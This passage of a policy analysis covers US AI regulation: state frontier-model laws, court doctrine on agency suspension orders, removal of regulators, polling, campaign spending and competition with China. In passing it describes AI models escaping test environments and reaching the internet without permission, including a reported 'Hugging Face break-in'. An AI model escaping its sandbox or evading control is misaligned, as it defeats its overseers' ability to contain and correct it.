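Developers that comply with these laws can train and release a model without any official's approval. The main remedy for a violation is a fine. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in four months after it happened, and did so under older laws rather than SB 53. Congress may also displace the state laws. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026) that the FRONTIER Act would federalize all three (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

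### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditing AI systems. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. CIO Dive does not describe either bill as requiring developers to hire anyone or as letting an auditor or official block a model. Under California's usual schedule, both laws would take effect on January 1, 2027.

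SB 813 was originally more ambitious. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that required the Government Operations Agency to establish a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The bill's title still included the commission at a July 1 hearing. The final law's title, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), mentions only independent verification organizations, so legislators probably dropped the commission over the summer, as they had the Frontier Model Division two years earlier.

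Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, nonetheless calls it a landmark. In his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he argued that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. The two laws could make audits elsewhere more trustworthy. Illinois requires an audit, and the same companies operate in both states, so they might choose auditors from California's registry if Illinois accepts them.

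### Whether disclosure and audits are enough

All three frontier AI laws require developers to inform the state. Only Illinois requires outside audits; California legislators removed them from SB 53 before passing it. Neither California nor New York enacted the proposed ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers and be able to shut down the hardware, but this rule also failed.

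Supporters of starting with disclosure can point out that these laws became law and SB 1047 did not. Disclosure also supplies the empirical evidence that Newsom found lacking in 2024, and California can fine a company for breaking a promise it has published. Later laws can add to earlier ones, as Illinois's did when it required audits about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. A state with no testers of its own would have trouble defending in court an order to stop a model, so it makes sense to collect information first.

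Critics reply that a company can comply fully with an inadequate safety plan. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the state laws "necessary steps" but objects that they do not guarantee an adequate framework. Suppose a developer has promised to stop training if a model can break out of its test environment, and a model then does so. The developer could rewrite the promise, publish the change and continue training. An auditor would find a violation only if the developer continued training before changing the promise.

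The first serious test of SB 53 supports its critics. The state judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, so the law did not even produce information about one of the most alarming incidents so far. Legislators could fix this by defining incidents more broadly. They would still need to decide what the state may do when a report describes a danger but the developer has broken no promise or law.

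ARI proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for frameworks and have government examiners test the models themselves. Senior officials could also halt training, internal use or release, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That limit protects companies better than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, but the government would need to have its evidence ready almost at once. A state could copy the idea only if it already had engineers who understood the model, and New York and Illinois could use the money from their assessments to hire some.

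## What American courts would require

If a federal agency ordered a developer to stop training a model, the developer could sue to overturn the order. Judges would ask whether Congress gave the agency that power, whether the agency explained its decision, whether the developer had a fair chance to respond, and whether the order restricted speech. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such an order, so lawyers have to reason from cases about power plants, fishing boats, airbags and encryption software.

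### Clear authority from Congress

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a question of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal toward gas, wind and solar. Judges are most suspicious when an agency claims a large new power under an old law.

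Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have "no doubt" that a system of government approval for AI models would raise a major question. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to run one, so Congress would have to grant it. The statute would have to clearly cover restrictions on models, but it would not need to list every measure.

The justices disagree about the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), they ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not allow tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), only three of the six relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. An AI order based on vague old wording could therefore lose the votes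 of both groups, while a statute that plainly named the power could satisfy both.

Judges also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice after 40 years. A judge would therefore decide what "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act, although the commerce secretary's view might be persuasive.

Courts defer to agencies more on technical facts than on the meaning of legal terms. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. An AI agency would therefore have more latitude in judging whether a model can attack a power grid than in deciding whether a danger six months away is "imminent".

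Since *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a law that delegates power to an agency has had to give it an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing it in only one year, 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a law that lets an agency charge telephone companies to subsidize service in poor and rural areas. A law that defines catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage gives more guidance than many the Court has approved.

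Delegating power to a private body is legally riskier than delegating it to a government agency. A federal appeals court ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) that FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers, probably cannot expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission has had a chance to review the decision. The similar body reportedly planned for AI would need the same kind of government review. The FRONTIER Act's verification organizations mostly avoid the problem because they only report their findings and leave officials to issue orders.

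### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts overturn agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration withdrew the rule because most manufacturers planned to install belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal because officials had not considered simply requiring airbags.

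An agency must examine the relevant evidence, consider the important alternatives and explain how the evidence led to its decision. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), government lawyers cannot defend a decision in court with reasons the agency did not give when it made it. An order suspending a training run would need to state which tests the model had failed and why a smaller step, such as disconnecting the model from the internet, would not be enough.

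An order addressed to one company doesn't have to go through public comment, but general safety standards usually do. Mark and Scher note that White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before the comment period and another 90 after it. With 60 days for comments, that makes

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days,

before counting the time to draft anything. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from most of this process. That would let standards keep up with the technology, but it would also remove an early chance for outsiders to find mistakes.

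Some of the evidence may be classified, and in civil cases judges can read classified material without showing it to the company. But the company is still entitled to see some of the evidence against it. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) arose after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The FRONTIER Act sends challenges to a trial court bound by that ruling.

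An agency's order would be safer in court if unclassified evidence alone could support it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The Court relied on the public record and not on the government's classified filings, a choice Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of in a separate opinion.

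### A hearing for the developer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts would decide how much process an AI company is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the public's interest in acting without more procedure.

The government must normally hold a hearing before it takes away someone's property or license. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended an uninsured driver's license after an accident without asking whether he might have been at fault, and the Supreme Court held that the state should have given him a hearing on that question first. Emergencies are an exception. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Court let city inspectors seize rotten poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterward.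 Mark and Scher think courts would probably extend this reasoning to a dangerous model if the agency had evidence of an impending emergency.

A developer that had never received a license would have a weaker claim than one that was losing its license. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person must have a legitimate entitlement to a benefit, not just hope to receive it. Mark and Scher therefore recommend licenses that expire unless the agency renews them, and a statute that specifies the stage of development at which an entitlement begins. A company might also demand compensation for money it had already spent on a model, but that claim would not by itself invalidate the order.

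### Free speech, weights and code

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code, which programmers read and discuss, can be protected speech. It did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only a computer reads. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but lawyers still study its reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

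Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights, because engineers explain algorithms to one another but nobody communicates by reading trillions of numbers. The counterargument is that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court may find it hard to separate what the model does from what it expresses. Required safety training could also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

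That counterargument is stronger against limits on a released model's output than against a pause in training. Suspending a training run stops a computation but leaves the engineers free to publish their ideas. *TikTok v. Garland* also helps the government. The justices assumed that free-speech review applied and still upheld the law unanimously, citing the risk that China would collect Americans' data. But a court would probably strike down a suspension order if the company could show that officials had issued it to punish the company for criticizing them.

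Restrictions on publication carry more legal risk. If weights count as speech, an agency that licenses their release may have to follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case that requires quick decisions and prompt access to a court, and puts the burden of proof on the government. A ban on publishing research would face an even harder test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which requires the government to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

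### Dismissing the regulator

The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies for any reason. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such agencies.

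Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. Neither Congress nor the courts "may saddle him with those with whom he cannot work", he wrote, as Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" in her dissent.

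An AI regulator would almost certainly fall under this ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated writing binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive power. The president could therefore dismiss the commissioners in ControlAI's plan without cause, whatever the length of their terms. The ruling would change little for the FRONTIER Act, which never protected its under secretary from dismissal.

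The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, keep her job while her lawsuit continued. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. The Court also upheld job protection for the Fed's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

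Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners, or votes from both parties, before an agency acts. Such rules would guard against abuse of the power to restrict AI, but would also make it easier for a president to prevent restrictions. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to suspend a model. The president could not use the commission against a disfavored company without at least one opposition vote. But a president who wanted to protect a favored company could fire the two opposition members, leaving too few votes to suspend any model.

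The Court also left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as saying that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A testing office within Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, could therefore evaluate models and publish its findings without answering to the White House. It could not give orders to developers, and it would need their consent or a congressional subpoena to see a model.

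Staff below the top level face some uncertainty too. The Court didn't decide whether a president can directly remove officials whom an agency head appoints. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect civil-service protections and judges inside agencies. An AI agency can't yet promise its evaluators that their civil-service protections will last.

### Money outside annual appropriations

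Congress has more freedom to protect an agency's budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, without a yearly vote in Congress. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this was constitutional. A funding law has to identify a source of public money and what the agency may spend it on, but it can remain in force indefinitely.

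Congress could therefore let an AI regulator collect fees from developers and spend them on testing and enforcement every year. Under the ruling, though, hostile officials or a later Congress could still reduce the money. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. That July Congress cut the bureau's funding limit by almost half. A statute for an AI regulator could make the payments automatic, so that a hostile director could not decline them.

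### One suspension order under two kinds of law

Suppose an American company is training an unreleased model in Texas, with American staff and its own chips. Tests of an early version show that it can break into the control systems of power grids, and it has twice reached the internet without permission. The commerce secretary orders the company to suspend the run for 45 days.

With good evidence, the order would probably survive a court challenge under a law like the FRONTIER Act. Such a law would expressly allow the order, which should settle the major questions objection. The company's best argument would be that the danger was not "imminent", which a judge would decide. The secretary would also need a written record connecting the test results to a plausible attack on the grid. The danger could justify acting before a hearing if one followed soon. A free-speech claim would probably fail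 because the order would stop a computation, not a publication.

Without such a statute, the secretary would have to rely on an older law for the power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* finds that older laws could support some tracking and partial licensing, but not a complete system of oversight.

| Existing authority | What it could do | Obstacle to suspending this run |
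|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a license to send a model abroad or share controlled technology with foreigners | Training with American staff is not an export |
| IEEPA | Block transactions involving foreign countries or nationals | The threat must come substantially from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Collect information; direct materials and services toward national defense | Presidents have used it to increase production, not to stop it |
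| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close some electronic devices in an emergency | It is unclear whether the law covers AI data centers |
| FTC Act | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices | The FTC would have to prove likely harm to consumers |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Require safety measures from contractors | A company can give up the contract |

Export control would be the strongest of these if the company employed foreign engineers, because losing access to them could interrupt the run. Harvard Law Review raises the possibility that the Commerce Department could have listed Anthropic's models as controlled items in June instead of relying on a letter. American staff would still have access to a listed model, though. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company might be unable to challenge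 a decision as poorly reasoned, but it could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions, so its wording supports the order better than it supported tariffs. To show the foreign threat that the law requires, the government could cite the company's foreign investors or the risk that China would steal the model. But the danger in this example comes mainly from an American model on American computers. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

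The Defense Production Act is a better tool for demanding information than for stopping work. President Biden used it in an order requiring reports on large training runs, and nobody had challenged that requirement in court when President Trump revoked the order. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is legally dubious to claim that the act covers only production, but Mark and Scher find the litigation risk too high to rely on the act. The institute also says that using the act to redirect companies away from dangerous models would be more aggressive than any previous use. Congress last renewed the act in 2019, through September 2025, so a new order would also depend on a later extension.

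An order under the new statute is therefore much more likely to survive. Legal researchers are confident that broad oversight needs an act of Congress. They are less sure how a court would treat a particular order, and the institute declines to estimate the chances because they depend so much on the details. Mark and Scher are optimistic about a well-drafted law, but Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their doubts about existing powers carry more weight, because using those powers would be a quicker way to restrict AI. *Learning Resources* has since strengthened those doubts.

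A legally weak order can still take effect before a judge rules on it, as the June controls on Anthropic's models did. A developer can ask for a temporary injunction, but it may hesitate to sue officials whose cooperation it needs for its next release.

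## Why public concern has not yet produced a federal regulator

An American regulator would need a new statute to have secure legal powers, and many voters seem to want AI regulated. In an NBC exit poll at the November 3, 2026 midterms, 56 percent of voters gave AI and data centers crucial or major weight when choosing a candidate for Congress. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Polls had found similar unease for years, yet Congress has not created a regulator, partly because much of this concern is about things other than frontier models.

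### What the polls measured

In the NBC poll, 23 percent of voters chose "crucial" and 33 percent chose "major". Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the question as being about data centers, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as covering AI as well. Either way, someone with no opinion about dangerous models could have answered "crucial" because of a data center planned nearby.

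CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports a similar result from interviews with thousands of voters, but this is weak confirmation because NBC and CBS have shared an exit poll in past elections. CBS adds that data centers were not the most important issue. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, voters cared more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

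TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey that asked people to explain their views of data centers in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centers also symbolize a fear of losing work to AI. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

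UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports on a CNBC survey that focused more directly on advanced AI. A majority of registered voters wanted companies to pause its development until Congress passes rules, but they might have wanted a pause to protect jobs, to prevent a catastrophe or both.

| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
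| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Importance of AI and data centers to their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | A new data center in their community | 76% opposed |
| Survey in TPM, August 2026 | 1,000 adults | Data centers in their community | 65% opposed |
| CNBC survey, 2026 | Registered voters | Pausing advanced AI until Congress passes rules | 52% for, 32% against |
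| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Whether they worry more about too little or too much government regulation of AI | 58% too little, 21% too much |

None of these results measures support for a new agency. Politicians can respond to most of them by voting to restrict data centers or protect electricity customers, and public concern has led to votes of both kinds. Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to limit data centers. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect customers from the energy costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

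### Large costs for a few companies

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a law is hard to pass when a few companies would bear its costs and everybody would share its benefits. The companies know what they stand to lose, while each beneficiary would gain too little to organize in support of it.

Suppose that a regulator lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $10 billion a year, which the country's roughly 130 million households share:

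$10 billion ÷ 130 million = $77 per household.

Suppose the regulator costs five developers $200 million each per year, or $1 billion in total, and its benefits are worth $10 billion. Each company could sensibly spend millions on lobbyists to avoid that loss. But few people would call their representative over a $77 share of the benefits, especially when they would never see the catastrophe that was prevented.

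Wilson thought such laws could still pass when a scandal or an accident gave a skilled campaigner the public's attention. The Hugging Face break-in was such an opportunity, but a weak one because it injured nobody. AI differs from his pattern in that one of the rich companies is paying for much of the campaign for stricter rules.

### What the campaign money achieved

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light national rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the $80 million raised by Public First's super PAC came from Anthropic. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.)

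| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | At least 41 | 10 |

The first count left two races unresolved. One was Mississippi's Senate race. Leading the Future backed Cindy Hyde-Smith, who lost, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*.

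Together the two networks spent at least $117 million. The crypto industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

Leading the Future's high success rate is little evidence of its influence, because it gave most of its money to candidates who were already likely to win. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a WIRED report that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. The group spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

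The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's frontier AI law, lost 39 percent to 35. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Money alone cannot explain his loss, since his supporters outspent his opponents. But other legislators saw that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in attack ads. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that Leading the Future meant to "intimidate" them.

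The threat from AI donors may be weaker now. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help. Some politicians took Leading the Future's support without adopting its views. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

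Even so, opponents need less influence than supporters, because they have to win at only one stage. Suppose that a bill must get through a House committee, the House, a Senate committee, the Senate and the president, with an independent 80 percent chance at each stage. Its chance of becoming law is

0.8^5 = 0.33.

If lobbyists cut the chance at one stage to 40 percent, the overall chance falls to 16 percent. To make up for that, supporters would have to raise the chance at each of the other four stages to 95 percent.

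### Eight committees for one bill

The bipartisan draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act shows how many stages legislation can go through. It covered subjects from research funding to teacher training, and as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it, Saxena reports. Its drafters split it into separate bills. The House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

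Several Democratic senators want a special committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján wrote to Senate leaders that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Democratic leader to set up such a committee. But committee chairs gain influence from controlling a subject and seldom want to share it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming Democratic chairs in the House have also lobbied against a special panel.

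Luján would have his committee complement the existing ones to reassure their chairs. That weakens the remedy, because the existing committees could still delay bills if the new one can't send them to the floor. Giving it that power, however, would give the chairs a much stronger reason to oppose it.

Earlier attempts at coordination in Congress have had little success. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI, which led to a bipartisan plan to spend at least $32 billion on the technology. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that public hearings would have helped people understand why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson refused in 2025 to reconvene a bipartisan AI task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags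 about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. Democrats then formed their own commission.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, divides people who might otherwise agree on a regulator. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

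In December 2025 Trump tried another way, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

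Companies argue that because they train a model once and offer it in every state, the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the whole country. The burden on frontier developers is light at present because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are so similar, but it could grow. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats won their first majority of governorships since 2011 and took full control of six more states.

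Defenders of state laws reply that no federal law could yet replace them. After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who oppose preempting stronger state rules and who refuse money from AI super PACs (Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). Some Democrats would accept a compromise. Representative Josh Gottheimer said in December 2025 that he could support a pause on state AI laws if states could still protect children.

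The obvious bargain is to preempt state laws, as companies want, in return for creating a federal regulator, but each side fears that it will concede first and get nothing. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, states would lose some powers at once, while the federal office might need more than a year to receive its first audit. Congress could reduce this fear by delaying preemption until the regulator is working. Trahan's revision avoids the problem by leaving stricter state laws in force, but that denies many companies what they want most and may remove a reason for Trump to sign the bill.

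### Doubts about government itself

People can want regulation and still doubt that the government would do it well. In a 2024 Pew survey, 58 percent of Americans worried more about too little AI regulation than too much, but 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

Some legislators share these doubts. Representative Maxwell Frost said of Congress at an April meeting, "I don't have faith in this institution" (AP, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Frost wants safeguards but doubts that Congress can act. Others think a new agency is unnecessary. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in September that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). But those laws, like Hawley's liability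 proposal, mostly apply after harm occurs. Conservatives who fear political abuse have a more recent reason for caution, since officials shut down Fable in June without publishing an explanation.

Supporters also disagree about what form an agency should take. Representative Ro Khanna wants one like those that regulate nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Three Democratic senators back a permanent safety board in the Commerce Department (IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*). Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed prefers an independent agency.

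### Competition with China

Opponents of strict regulation argue that the United States cannot restrain its own companies while China's race ahead. Advanced AI may give a country better weapons, stronger cyber defenses and a richer economy. Because the best models help build better ones, the advantage may also compound, and a country that falls behind might never catch up. An American regulator could stop an American training run but not a Chinese one. If AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, it would be even worse for an authoritarian rival to control the most capable systems.

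Leading Republicans make versions of this case. In June, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts* quoted the White House's prediction that the country with the biggest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which also reports Trump's argument that excessive oversight could weaken the country against China. Speaker Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

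This argument implies a higher value for *D*, the loss from stopping a safe model, in the formula for the two ways a regulator can be wrong. How much higher depends on how long the stop lasts and how many companies must obey it. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A 45-day order to one company would use up a quarter of its lead while its American competitors kept working. The open-ended pause in the Sanders-Casar bill could use up the whole lead. A duty to report incidents would take almost no time.

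Clayton compares AI with aviation, where he says the country promoted the industry and safety together. The comparison is good, but it supports having a regulator, because American aviation developed alongside an agency that can ground aircraft.

A regulator could also help protect the US lead by requiring developers to guard their models against theft. In October, Clayton cited the arrest of an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in a company conference room (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). He warned companies to guard against both commercial and state espionage, though he did not claim that a foreign government was responsible in this case. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told legislators in April that the country could lose its edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns about AI.

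Another reply is to slow China down too. In his September essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The administration has been less strict. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then, according to records released in November by the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It is hard to argue that competition with China rules out a safety agency but allows these sales.

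Chip controls can make cooperation with China harder. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that both sides of the American debate over slowing AI wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, though those rules mainly cover content. For the United States and China to both limit dangerous training, each would need a way to verify that the other was complying. Inspectors could check chip records, chip locations and the electricity use of data centers, as they could under a domestic license, but each government would have to let foreigners examine some of its most sensitive computers. Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese counterparts on tests and verification methods.

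On September 25, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped model, but it would not show whether either was secretly training a model. Four days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

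Competition with China is therefore a good reason to avoid a long pause that binds only American companies, but a poor reason to reject incident reports, security inspections or short suspensions.

### Companies that ask for regulation

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, 2026, according to Reuters, although in 2025 Sam Altman had opposed mandatory government approval of releases. Amodei published his essay on September 12. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

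A company can sincerely want a law that forces it to do what it won't do alone. Suppose two developers both think slower work is safer, and each scores the possible outcomes by how much it likes them.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Companies A and B each score one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. A law that slows both solves the problem. But a company might also ask for that law because it expects smaller rivals to struggle with the cost, so a public request is weak evidence of its motives.

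OpenAI's record makes people suspicious. Bores mocked the company for claiming to have supported bills that it had lobbied against (Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*). Brockman helped fund the super PAC that opposed Bores, though he withdrew another planned $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Anthropic has spent money to support candidates who favor stricter rules, which fits its public position, but it also has an interest in what those rules require.

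Money from both camps has also reached the House Democrats' AI commission. Leading the Future endorsed one of its co-chairs, Josh Gottheimer, and Public First supported another, Valerie Foushee. This gives voters a reason to doubt that the commission is independent, though it doesn't prove that either co-chair will follow a donor's wishes.

A better test is whether a company supports a specific provision that would have restricted it. OpenAI could, for example, endorse giving a regulator the power to order corrections that would have covered its test environment on July 5. Companies that support only general principles can still lobby against each strict clause when legislators write the bill.

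### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 3, 2027, with 56 of the 100 senators, counting two independents. They reached 260 House seats on December 3, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). Those majorities are enough to pass a bill in the House, but not to overcome a Republican filibuster in the Senate or a presidential veto.

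| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
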